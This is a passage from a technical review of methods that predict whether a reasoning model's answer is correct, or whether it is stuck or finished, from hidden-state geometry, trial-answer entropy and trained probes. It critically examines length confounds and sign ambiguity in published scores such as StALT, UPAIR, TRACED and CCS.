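StALT = average over t of Σ w(t, l) · D(t, l)

For example, a token in a two-layer model might have G = 8 and D = 5 in the upper layer, and G = 3 and D = 2 in the lower layer. The upper layer's weight is e⁸/(e⁸ + e³), or 0.993, so the token contributes 0.993 · 5 + 0.007 · 2 = 4.98. The lower layer hardly matters because the exponential turns a difference of 5 in G into a weight ratio of about 148.

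The same thing happens in real models. When Furuya and Tanimura reduced τ to zero, which puts all the weight on one layer at each token, the AUROC stayed the same to four decimal places in eight of ten tests and changed by at most 0.0003 in the other two. In practice, StALT finds the layer that changes a token's vector most and measures how far that layer's output has moved since the previous token. The choice of layer matters, because weighting all layers equally lowers the AUROC for Qwen3-8B from 0.74 to 0.67 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

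Furuya and Tanimura compared StALT with several other label-free scores, including the number of output tokens, which ranks shorter outputs higher. Besides MATH-500 and GPQA, they used GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that they split into STEM and non-STEM subjects. The table averages their AUROCs over three Qwen3 models and over two other reasoning models, SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b.

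| Questions | Token count, Qwen3 | StALT, Qwen3 | Token count, other two | StALT, other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro, STEM | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

On the Qwen3 models, where Furuya and Tanimura first saw the pattern, StALT ties with token count on three sets of questions and is slightly better on the other two. On the other two reasoning models, token count works better on all five sets. StALT is close to chance on two models not trained for long reasoning, with AUROCs from 0.41 to 0.59.

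### What happens to StALT when the task changes

Furuya and Tanimura also varied how much reasoning a model had to do and measured StALT. On 472 mathematics problems with whole-number answers, StALT and accuracy were both lowest for the base version of Qwen3-4B, higher for the trained version with its thinking mode off, and highest with thinking on.

Next they put part or all of a solution by DeepSeek-R1 into the prompt. The more of the solution Qwen3-4B received, the more problems it solved and the less it wrote. StALT fell for both correct and incorrect answers. The overall average fell when the prompt contained half the solution but recovered when it contained the whole solution, because more answers were then correct and correct answers have higher StALT.

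Finally, they trained Qwen3-4B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the same problems. Accuracy rose slightly, while StALT fell steadily.

Furuya and Tanimura conclude that StALT reflects how much reasoning goes on inside the model, which fits all three results. That interpretation also makes StALT a doubtful measure of progress. A model given a worked solution progresses quickly and has a high chance of success from the first token, but its StALT is lower than that of a model working without one. StALT can rank attempts made under the same conditions, but a rise or fall between conditions is weak evidence about success.

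The GPQA result fits less well. StALT was highest with the thinking mode off, although those answers were the shortest. Turning thinking on raised accuracy substantially and lowered StALT to the base model's level. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that long traces on science questions contain many passages of recalled facts, which lower the per-token average. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it.

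### The size of the hidden states

An even simpler signal is the norm |h|, the length of each hidden state vector, which does not measure movement. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Tell-Tale Norm* that the norm indicates how intensely a model is reasoning. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a small number of features that are easier to interpret, and looked for features that were more active when a model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. These features were strongest in the last quarter of the layers. The norm also rose sharply in those layers and was higher when the model reasoned.

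The explanation is the Pythagorean theorem. If reasoning adds a component r to a hidden state b, and r is at right angles to b, then

|b + r|² = |b|² + |r|²

In the models that Zhang and colleagues measured, the two components had lengths of about 186 and 117 and were nearly at right angles, so their combined length was about 220. The extra activity makes the vector about 18% longer, but any component added at right angles would also lengthen it, whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound.

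They also report rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the norm and the activity of the reasoning features. A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and compares only the order of the values. They calculated the correlations across layers, and any two quantities that both grow in later layers will correlate, whatever they measure.

An intervention by Zhang and colleagues gives better evidence. They shrank the high-norm states in the last quarter of the layers to a tenth of their size, and accuracy fell much further than when they shrank the same number of states at random. The model evidently depends on its high-norm states. But shrinking a long vector to a tenth of its size removes more than shrinking a short one, so the larger change may explain some of the difference.

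To choose among several answers to a question, they sum the norms over every token and the upper two thirds of the layers, and take the answer with the highest total. Across this method and two others that intervene while the model is writing, they report an average relative improvement of 4.5%, and 9.1% on hard problems such as AIME. They caution that the norm measures how intensely a model deliberates, not whether it is right.

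### How much of the signal is length

The total norm grows with every token, so an answer with twice as many tokens gets twice the score if the average norm is the same. Zhang and colleagues found much higher totals on AIME and GPQA than on easier tests and took this as a sign of more intense reasoning, but longer answers alone would produce the same result.

The three scores of Vilas and colleagues depend on length too, though less obviously. Suppose that every update has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. This is a natural starting point, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The drift then has length √(N − 1), and

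Net Change = √(N − 1) / N

Cumulative Change = N − 1

Aligned Change = 1 / √(N − 1)

Nothing about the quality of the reasoning enters these formulas, but all three scores change with the length of the trace:

| Tokens | Segments | Net | Cumulative | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 8,500 | 17 | 0.24 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 25,000 | 50 | 0.14 | 49 | 0.14 |

In every column, the shorter trace looks better. Vilas and colleagues divide the drift by N to control for length. But on this kind of path the drift grows only with the square root of N, so dividing by N overcorrects. Since short traces are more often right, a score that reflected only length would have an AUROC well above 0.5.

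They did not publish an AUROC for token count, but they tested a rule that picks the shortest of five answers. It was 1.4 points less accurate on average than a majority vote, so they call length an unreliable guide to correctness. This comparison doesn't settle whether length is reliable, because picking the shortest answer to one problem is a different task from ranking traces from many problems. Their own program could also fall back on a majority vote, while the shortest-answer rule could not.

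Another experiment by Vilas and colleagues controls better for trace length, although they ran it for a different purpose. They recomputed Net and Cumulative Change at fixed points in each trace, using only the text so far. After 4,000 tokens, every trace still running has eight segments, so the number of segments cannot distinguish correct traces from incorrect ones. The AUROC at that point was above 0.6. Some signal therefore seems to remain when length is held fixed, though less than the full-trace figures suggest. As with the full traces, they scored all the problems together, so recognizing hard problems would still raise the AUROC.

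StALT is less exposed to this objection because it is an average per token. It could still correlate with length for other reasons, and its similarity to token count in the Qwen3 results gives reason to suspect that it does. Furuya and Tanimura therefore grouped Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 answers by length, and StALT still separated right answers from wrong ones within the groups. This is evidence that StALT carries information beyond length, but it covers one model and one set of problems, and the groups are coarse enough that answers within them still differ somewhat in length.

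### Correcting for length

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, studied the effect of length directly. They measured the directness of a path:

directness = |last hidden state − first hidden state| / length of the path

A straight path has a directness of 1, and one that returns to its start has a directness of 0. Directness is closely related to Aligned Change. The updates add up to the drift, so if they are all equally long, their average cosine with the drift equals the drift's length divided by the path's length. Biologists who track animals have long known that such ratios fall as a path gets longer.

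Gjølbye and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, on 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). They rated the difficulty of each problem from the results of 32 models. To correct for length, they fitted a line for each model and layer that predicts directness from the logarithm of the token count. They then subtracted the predicted directness from the actual value, so a positive difference means a path is more direct than usual for its length.

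On programming problems, the correction changed the reasoning models' median rank correlation between difficulty and directness from −0.73 to +0.41. Paths on harder problems had looked less direct mostly because they were longer, but they were more direct for their length. For the ordinary models, the corrected correlation was near zero, at −0.04.

Reasoning models and ordinary models differed much less on mathematics and satisfiability. On mathematics, the corrected medians were +0.05 for reasoning models and −0.11 for ordinary ones. On satisfiability, they were +0.26 and +0.24.

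The result also depends on how one corrects for length. Replacing the logarithm of the length with one over its square root gave nearly the same results (rank correlation 0.96). Taking logarithms of both directness and length gave results unrelated to the original ones (−0.003), and comparing problems within bands of similar length gave results negatively correlated with them (−0.62). Gjølbye and colleagues report that the gap between reasoning and ordinary models on programming remains under all four corrections, though its size varies. The reversal is less well supported, because no theory establishes which correction is right for a real trace.

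Their experiment concerns difficulty, so it does not show whether length-corrected directness predicts a right answer, but it does suggest a risk for Aligned Change. Hard problems produce more wrong answers and, before the correction, have lower directness, which helps a score that treats directness as a good sign. If hard problems have higher directness after the correction, the same score could become much less accurate or even tend to rank wrong answers above right ones. Computing an AUROC from length-corrected scores would settle this, using only the traces and labels that Vilas and colleagues already have.

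### Which way to read a score

Someone still has to decide whether a high score from a formula indicates a right or a wrong answer. On MATH-500, Furuya and Tanimura found that CoE-C had an AUROC of 0.72 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model without a thinking mode, and 0.29 on Qwen3-8B. Applied as published to Qwen3-8B, the formula would rank the wrong answer above the right one in 71% of pairs. Reversing the ranking would raise the AUROC to 0.71, but without labels a user would have no way to know that it needed reversing.

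No simple rule predicts the direction. Not all reasoning models need the reverse reading, since CoE-C reached 0.71 without reversal on SmolLM3-3B, which is also a reasoning model. The direction can also change within one model. For gpt-oss-20b, CoE-C scored 0.39 on the STEM subjects of MMLU-Pro and 0.65 on the others.

The problem was already visible in 2024, when Wang and colleagues tested Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics. CoE-R scored 0.38 and CoE-C scored 0.77, although both combine the same distances and angles. The distances alone scored 0.75, so the angle term in CoE-R must have reversed the result. Vilas and colleagues found the same problem when they measured the distances between layers in the models they tested. On AIME, the AUROC was 0.80 for the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.30 for Qwen3-14B.

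Scores that follow movement over time have had a more consistent direction. Once Vilas and colleagues had reversed Cumulative Change, all three of their scores had an AUROC above 0.5 for every model and dataset. StALT did too on all five reasoning models. Length may be part of the reason, at least for the Vilas scores. Furuya and Tanimura found that ranking shorter answers higher gave an AUROC above 0.5 in all 35 combinations of model and dataset they tested, so any score that falls with length would also have a consistent direction. One could set the sign of a new score without labels by choosing the direction that favors short traces, but this would assume that short traces are usually right. Not everyone would make that choice, since the total norm used by Zhang and colleagues favors long answers.

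A small set of labeled traces is usually enough to determine whether a higher score indicates a correct or an incorrect answer. If a score has a true AUROC of 0.7, the usual approximation for its standard error implies that ten correct and ten incorrect traces, each from a different problem, would give the right direction about 95% of the time. But the results for gpt-oss-20b suggest that a score like CoE-C would need this check for every new kind of question as well as every new model.

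## Telling a stuck model from one that has finished

A model's hidden states may barely change because it is stuck, or because it has settled on an answer and is only restating or checking it. *Hidden-State Signals in Iterative LLM Repair*, a small experiment posted on the Hugging Face forum, found both cases when Qwen2.5-7B tried to repair one program with five bugs. The experiment compared the hidden state every 50 tokens with all earlier ones. Similarity was high when the model was going in circles, but also when it had found a stable, correct solution, so prompts triggered by high similarity interrupted the model in both cases. Two of eight runs succeeded with these prompts and three of eight without them, which is too few runs to tell whether the prompts did any harm.

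Only the level of V, the chance of success from the current point, distinguishes a stuck model from one that has finished. Measuring V requires labels, so researchers instead use the model's confidence in the answer it would give if it had to stop now. When there is little movement, low confidence suggests that the model is stuck, and high confidence suggests that it has finished. But models can be confident and wrong, so confidence can at best show that the model has settled on an answer.

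### Asking for an answer early

Most confidence signals rely on a *trial answer*. A program pauses the trace, appends a phrase such as "The answer is", and lets the model complete it. The program then discards the phrase and the answer, and the trace resumes where it stopped.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each of the m tokens of the trial answer, and take the average:

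H = −(1/m) · Σⱼ Σᵤ pⱼ(u) log pⱼ(u)

Here j indexes the answer's tokens and u indexes the vocabulary. On 100 problems from mathematics, science, coding and logic, the entropy started high, fell abruptly and then stayed low. The fall came about a third of the way through traces on easy problems and just over halfway through those on hard ones. For one Qwen3 model, fewer than 20% of trial answers were correct before the fall, and more than 60% were correct after it.

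The average curve probably makes the fall look sharper than it is. Xu and colleagues aligned the traces at their steepest drops before averaging them, which would produce a sharp drop even from noisy curves, although they also show individual traces with the same pattern. The accuracy figures matter more here, because if about 60% of the low-entropy answers are right, about 40% are confident errors.

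Another way to measure uncertainty is to sample several trial answers and see how much they differ. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) describes sampling five answers after each step. If they are 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.95. If all five agree, the entropy is zero. Chains of thought with steadily falling entropy had 2.5 times the odds of being correct, while the total drop from start to finish had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06).

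### Entropy after the end-of-thinking marker

A reasoning model writes a special marker when it stops thinking and begins its answer. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting*, append this marker after each paragraph of reasoning and compute the entropy of the next token, which they call EAT, without generating an answer. EAT tends to fall and then level off at about the point where the success rate of 128 sampled answers levels off. Some older models need the words "The final answer:" after the marker because the next token otherwise carries little information.

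To decide when EAT has settled, they keep a running mean M and a running variance S:

M ← 0.8 · M + 0.2 · EAT

S ← 0.8 · S + 0.2 · (EAT − M)²

The program stops the trace when S falls below a threshold. EAT could in principle settle at a high value, and the rule would then stop a model that was still unsure. But on GPQA questions that the model could not solve, EAT kept fluctuating and the traces ran to their token limit. The rule can therefore recognize many finished traces, but it does not detect when a model is stuck.

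Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Thinking* that a rule which waits only for a stable answer cannot tell a solved problem from a hopeless one. They add a test for a stuck model, which stops the trace if confidence does not rise on schedule. They set the schedule using a validation set with known answers, so the method is not fully label-free.

### When successive trial answers agree

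A simpler rule treats the model as finished once its trial answer stops changing. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) is an early statement of this idea. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested a version of it in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*. They took 1,500 traces on MATH-500 from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and found the first point in each where three trial answers in a row agreed and contained no hedging words such as "wait". The agreed answer was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the final answer when the same traces ran to the end. In one trace, the model gave 37, a wrong answer, ten times in a row and later reached the correct answer, 46.

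These early answers often depend on the wording of the request. Mo and colleagues put two differently worded requests to models at the same points in their traces. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace, compared with 16% in the final third. Two annotators also examined 134 cases in which the trial answers agreed on a wrong value. The model had settled on that value in only 24.6% of these cases. It had not converged on any answer in 56.7%, and the remaining 18.7% were artifacts of the answer format. A model can therefore give a stable trial answer while it is still working, before it is either stuck or finished.

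Models often finish early. *Settle* (2026) reports that 84% to 88% of traces on MATH-500 reached a correct answer early and kept it at every later check. The median point was 19% to 32% of the way through the trace, depending on the model. On a benchmark like this, a long stretch without movement usually means that the model has finished, but on problems it rarely solves, the model is more likely to be stuck. Some traces also reach a correct trial answer, then move to a wrong one and never recover, which *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls reasoning collapse.

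The signals differ widely in cost:

| Signal | Work at each check |
|---|---|
| Entropy after the end-of-thinking marker | About the same as generating one token |
| Confidence in a five-token trial answer | About five times as much |
| Agreement of trial answers, as Mo and colleagues measured it | Up to 32 tokens, repeated every 64 tokens of the trace |
| One complete sampled answer | More than 50 times as slow as EAT |
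| Entropy over five sampled answers | Five answers |

Generating a trial answer every 64 tokens can increase the total number of generated tokens by up to 50%. Less frequent checks add much less overhead. When Xu and colleagues used trial-answer entropy to stop traces early on AIME 2025, the number of tokens fell by 19% and the running time by 17%, so the checks offset only a small part of the time saved.

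### UPAIR's measures of progress and uncertainty

Yan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *UPAIR*, combine movement and confidence in one system, which they published in July 2026. UPAIR divides a trace into steps at paragraph breaks. After each step, it can average the hidden states of all tokens so far, including the question, at each layer in the last quarter of the model. Let z(t) be the average over those layers after step t. The first part of the progress measure is the angle between successive averages:

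G(t) = angle between z(t) and z(t − 1)

The second part concerns the route through the layers:

I(t) = (sum of the angles from each layer to the next) / (angle from the first of these layers to the last)

I is 1 if the average state turns steadily in one direction, and higher if it takes a detour. UPAIR combines the two as

Φ(t) = G(t) + λ · |I(t) − 2·I(t − 1) + I(t − 2)|

where λ is a constant. The term after λ is zero if I is constant or changes at a steady rate. UPAIR treats progress as over when Φ stays below 0.01 for two steps in a row.

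The uncertainty measure comes from a different model, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion weights distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This *proxy model* reads the question and the trace so far, and assigns a probability P(y) to each answer y in a set of candidates Y:

U(t) = −(1/|Y|) · Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

|Y| is the number of candidates. With four options, U is at most 0.5. Uncertainty counts as low if U stays below 5% of its maximum for two steps, which with four options means that one of them has about 99% of the probability. It counts as high if U stays above its average over the first few steps (at most five) for two steps. "High" is therefore relative, and a trace that begins with little uncertainty can cross the line after a small rise.

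The two measures give four combinations:

| | Φ still active | Φ near zero |
|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty | Healthy: continue | Stagnant: change strategy |
| Low uncertainty | No diagnosis: continue | Ready: stop if two further conditions hold |

Yan and colleagues do not diagnose the combination of low uncertainty and active progress because it does not point to a particular action. A model in this state could have found the answer and be checking it by a new method, or it could be working through the consequences of an early mistake.

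To stop a trace, UPAIR also requires that the proxy's preferred answer has stayed the same for two steps and that the reasoning model has produced its end-of-thinking marker. The second condition makes stopping safer, but it means UPAIR does not decide by itself that the reasoning is complete.

### How well UPAIR finds failing traces

Yan and colleagues tested UPAIR on Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The five benchmarks were MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. UPAIR flagged 64.3% of the traces that ended in a wrong answer as stagnant, compared with 5.4% of those that ended in a right one. Of the flagged traces, 80.3% were wrong, versus about 27% of all traces. Treated as a yes-or-no score, the flag has an AUROC of about 0.79.

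On individual benchmarks, the diagnosis flagged 46.0% to 83.7% of wrong traces but only 2.3% to 8.8% of right ones, so mixing easy and hard benchmarks does not explain the result.

However, a second set of figures in the paper doesn't match the main result. In a comparison of proxy models, the default proxy, which has 1.5 billion weights, flagged 82.1% of wrong traces and 32.9% of right ones. Yan and colleagues say they kept all other settings fixed, so the figures should match, and they do not explain the difference. At these rates, slightly more than half of the flagged traces would be right, and the AUROC would fall to about 0.75. Proxies with 7 and 14 billion weights gave similar results, flagging 33.1% and 30.1% of right traces.

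Both sets of figures also compare the diagnosis with whether the final answer was right, which does not show whether the model was stuck. A trace can end in a wrong answer without getting stuck, or get stuck and recover. A direct test would sample continuations from the point where UPAIR flags a trace and check whether the chance of success has stopped rising.

Another difficulty is that UPAIR averages hidden states over the whole text so far, so each new step moves the average less as the trace grows. Suppose that a new step has 100 tokens, and that its average state has the same magnitude as the average of the earlier text but points 30 degrees away from it. After 1,000 tokens, the step turns the overall average by 0.046 radians. After 10,000 tokens, it turns the average by only 0.005 radians, which is below the threshold of 0.01. The quantity I also changes more slowly for the same reason.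 A long trace can therefore appear to stop making progress even if its latest steps differ from the preceding text as much as its early steps did. Since long traces are more often wrong, some of UPAIR's success may come from length, and Yan and colleagues did not compare the diagnosis with a simple length limit.

Combining the two measures improved the diagnosis in the ablations, which are tests with parts of the system removed. On AIME 2025, the 14-billion-weight model got half of the problems wrong. Among traces selected for high uncertainty alone, 73.3% were wrong, compared with 75.0% for low movement alone and 91.7% for both together. But AIME has only 30 problems, and 73.3% would fit 11 wrong traces out of 15, while 91.7% would fit 11 out of 12. If those are the counts, adding the movement test to the uncertainty test removed only three correct traces.

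The full UPAIR system had the highest accuracy of all methods tested in each of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and it used up to 29.6% fewer tokens than ordinary generation. The largest gain in accuracy was for QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, from 50.0% to 66.7%. In that test, UPAIR corrected five wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong. All five corrections came from changing strategy after UPAIR classified a trace as stagnant. It changed strategy by periodically raising and lowering the probability of words associated with reflection. Applying the same adjustment to every trace from the start corrected two wrong answers and made five correct answers wrong.

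This contrast is good evidence that the choice of traces or the timing matters, but the sample is small. If a change of strategy were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct it, five corrections out of five would happen by chance one time in 32, and this was the best of 15 results. Comparing these changes with the same number made at random points would show how much the diagnosis contributes.

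Diagnosis took an average of 2.2 seconds per trace, compared with 253 seconds for generating the text. It is fast partly because UPAIR computes Φ only when uncertainty has been high or low for two steps.

### How far UPAIR is self-evaluation

UPAIR needs no training and computes its two measures without correctness labels. Its progress measure comes from the reasoning model's hidden states, but its confidence measure comes from the proxy, which reads only the text. The proxy therefore has no access to any uncertainty that the reasoning model doesn't put in writing. Yan and colleagues prefer a separate model because one that evaluates itself may reinforce its own mistakes. That may be sensible engineering, but it makes UPAIR an external monitor that uses some internal information.

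The system also needs a set of candidate answers. Multiple-choice questions include one, but for a mathematics problem or a programming task the system must get the candidates another way. If the set lacks the right answer, a wrong one could look certain.

Labels may also have influenced the thresholds. When Yan and colleagues varied the cutoffs for low uncertainty and for Φ on QwQ-32B and MATH-500, no other value gave higher accuracy than the defaults. This could be luck, or they may have chosen the defaults by comparing accuracy on labeled problems. They also suggest calibrating the cutoff for Φ on a few incorrect traces when finer control is needed, and finding those traces requires labels.

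The stagnant diagnosis requires high uncertainty, so it cannot catch a trace that is confidently wrong. If the hidden states of such a trace have also settled, UPAIR classes it as ready and may stop it. According to the main figures, the stagnant diagnosis misses 35.7% of wrong traces, though it may have missed some of them because their hidden states were still changing.

### Finished traces that look stuck

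UPAIR assumes that uncertainty is low once a model has finished. In *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give evidence that this is not always true. They collected 4,780 mathematics traces with correct answers and had a 27-billion-parameter language model mark the text that came after the answer was already well supported. They then had a separate evaluator model read each trace and measured how far the evaluator's hidden state moved from the end of one sentence to the end of the next.

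Average movement fell from 44.92 before the conclusion to 21.91 after it, and it was lower after the conclusion in 79% of the traces. Shorter sentences explain only part of the drop, since movement per token also fell, from 2.83 to 1.65. This supports the idea that hidden states slow down when a model has finished. However, the text after the conclusion always comes last, so a general slowing toward the end of long texts would give the same result. The hidden states also came from the evaluator, not from the models that wrote the traces.

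The evaluator's uncertainty about the answer rose as it read further past the conclusion. UPAIR treats little movement and rising uncertainty as signs of a stagnant trace. If uncertainty rises above its starting level, UPAIR would give the same diagnosis to a trace that already contains a well-supported answer as to one that never reached one. Changing strategy could then make things worse, although a model that has begun to doubt a correct answer is arguably stuck too.

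### Progress and curvature in TRACED

TRACED, a system by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, tries to assess reasoning from movement alone. It measures both how far a trace gets and how sharply it turns. Progress is the distance between the first and last states, divided by the number of tokens T:

M = |z(T) − z(0)| / T

For the turns, let v be the movement from one token to the next and a the change in v. The curvature at that token is

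κ = √(|v|²|a|² − (v · a)²) / |v|³

and TRACED averages it over the trace. Right answers tended to have high progress and low curvature. Wrong ones had the opposite pattern, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as stalling and hesitation. Net distance grew roughly as T^0.82 in correct traces and T^0.53 in incorrect ones, and a random walk would give T^0.5.

TRACED uses correctness labels twice. The vectors z are the hidden states' coordinates along eight directions, which Jiang and colleagues chose by comparing correct and incorrect traces. They then used the same kind of labels to fit a classifier to M and the average curvature. Performance leveled off at about 400 labeled traces. Across four models and six benchmarks, the AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.87. For a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion weights on GPQA, the AUROC was 0.78 with progress alone, 0.72 with curvature alone, and 0.83 with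 both.

Curvature might help distinguish a stuck model from a finished one, since the internal states of a hesitating model turn back and forth, while those of a finished model need not. Jiang and colleagues sorted parts of each trace into exploration, reflection and certainty. Exploration led back to reflection 37% of the time in incorrect traces, compared with 25% in correct ones, and this transition had the largest change in curvature.

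But the formula also depends on step size. If v = (1, 0) and a = (0, 1), the curvature is 1. Halving both vectors doubles the curvature to 2 without changing the shape of the path. Jiang and colleagues incorrectly describe the measure as independent of scale. A model that takes very small steps can therefore have high curvature whether it is stuck or finished.

M has a similar problem. Suppose a model reaches the right answer after 5,000 tokens, at a distance of 100 from its starting point, so M is 0.02. If it then checks the answer for another 5,000 tokens and ends at the same distance, M falls to 0.01. The classifier would treat that as a sign of a wrong answer, even though the answer hasn't changed.

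## What trained probes can read, and what labels add

TRACED reduces each trace to two numbers before it trains a classifier. A probe learns from the hidden state itself, so it can use any direction in which right and wrong traces differ. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),  σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. Each training example has a label y, which is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it isn't. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average of

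loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 when y is 1 and 2.30 when y is 0. The language model itself does not change.

Trained probes indicate how much information a label-free score could find in a model's hidden states. If a probe trained on thousands of labeled hidden states can't detect a property, a fixed formula applied to the same states probably can't either. A formula could still succeed where a probe fails, because a linear probe misses nonlinear patterns and a probe on a single hidden state can't detect changes across a trace, which StALT measures. A probe may also succeed only by picking up what is plain from the text, so a fair test compares it with a classifier given only the text.

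### Position in the trace

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues collected traces from three small models, each on about 25,000 mathematics questions, to train their ten-bin progress probes. They held out traces longer than 16,000 tokens as a separate test set. The table gives results for the middle-layer probes, with average error in bins.

| Model | Accuracy, up to 16,000 tokens | Error | Accuracy, longer traces | Error |
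|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 31% | 1.6 | 13% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% | 1.4 | 25% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 1.1 | 21% | 2.0 |

On long traces, the DeepScaleR probe did worse than always guessing the fifth bin, which gives an average error of 2.5. Its predictions may have depended partly on the number of tokens so far. In the training traces, token 8,000 is always at or past the halfway point, but in a 20,000-token trace it is only 40% of the way through.

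Even a perfect position probe would not measure progress toward a solution. Position depends on the trace's final length, which nobody knows until the trace ends. If a model at token 6,000 might write 4,000 more tokens or 9,000 more, the same hidden state is either 60% or 40% of the way through. Position also leaves out V, since a model that finds the answer at token 3,000 and one that makes a fatal error there both pass through the same ten bins.

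Self-consistency, the degree to which repeated attempts give the same answer, is another label that can be computed without knowing the correct answer. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) trained a small probe on it. Such a probe can learn how consistently a model answers, but a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer.

### Searching for truth without labels

An older method aimed at truth itself. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe on pairs of opposite statements. One pair is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Burns and colleagues first subtract the average "yes" state from every "yes" state, and likewise for "no", so that the probe can't simply read the last word. They then minimize

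loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The CCS loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever direction was more accurate. The sign of the geometric scores is ambiguous in the same way.

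Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, even one unrelated to truth, such as whether the question has an even number of words. If the probe outputs p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, both terms of the loss are zero for every question.

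That proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about movie reviews. With a 70-billion-weight model, accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, and many CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned her opinion instead of the reviewer's. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS and similar methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

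In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) traced part of this behavior to the second term of the loss, which pulls the probe toward directions in which the hidden states vary most. On Llama-2-7b, CCS was 100% accurate on simple comparisons but only 54% accurate on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports the later test of CCS that is closest to mathematical reasoning. CCS reached 67% on GSM8K, compared with 77% for a newer unsupervised method. The 67% is for the best layer and the better direction, and choosing them requires labels. CCS also needs pairs of opposite statements, which a running trace doesn't supply. A monitor would have to pause the model and append a statement such as "This approach will work" and its negation.

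In a reasoning trace, the most prominent feature might be the topic, or whether the model has just stated an answer. For example, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that appending any answer to a question shifts the hidden state in a very consistent direction, but this direction mostly marks the presence of an answer. The direction from wrong answers to right ones, which takes labels to find, was less consistent but identified right answers more accurately in every test.

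### Correctness at intermediate answers

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of six reasoning models and four datasets. Many of the best-performing probes were linear. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probes' AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH (competition problems), 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic (logic puzzles).

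The probes transferred unevenly across datasets. For the same Llama model, a probe trained on MATH reached 0.83 on GSM8K, while one trained on GSM8K reached 0.69 on AIME and 0.56 on KnowLogic. For QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH fell to 0.55 on the much easier GSM8K problems.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the probes' *calibration*. A probe is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of right answers, taken over groups of similar predictions. It ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 when the training and test problems came from the same dataset. On AIME, the Llama probe's error rose from 0.10 to 0.28 when it was trained on MATH instead, probably because right answers are much rarer on AIME. Good calibration doesn't prove that a probe can tell right answers from wrong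 ones, since a probe that always predicted the overall share of right answers would have almost no calibration error but an AUROC of 0.5.

The probes could partly predict whether an answer would be right before the model wrote it. On MATH, they were about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a passage, 69% halfway through and 79% at the end. But 77% of the training passages contained a right answer, so always predicting "right" would probably be almost as accurate as the probes were at the end. AUROC, which is more informative here, also rose as the model got closer to the answer.

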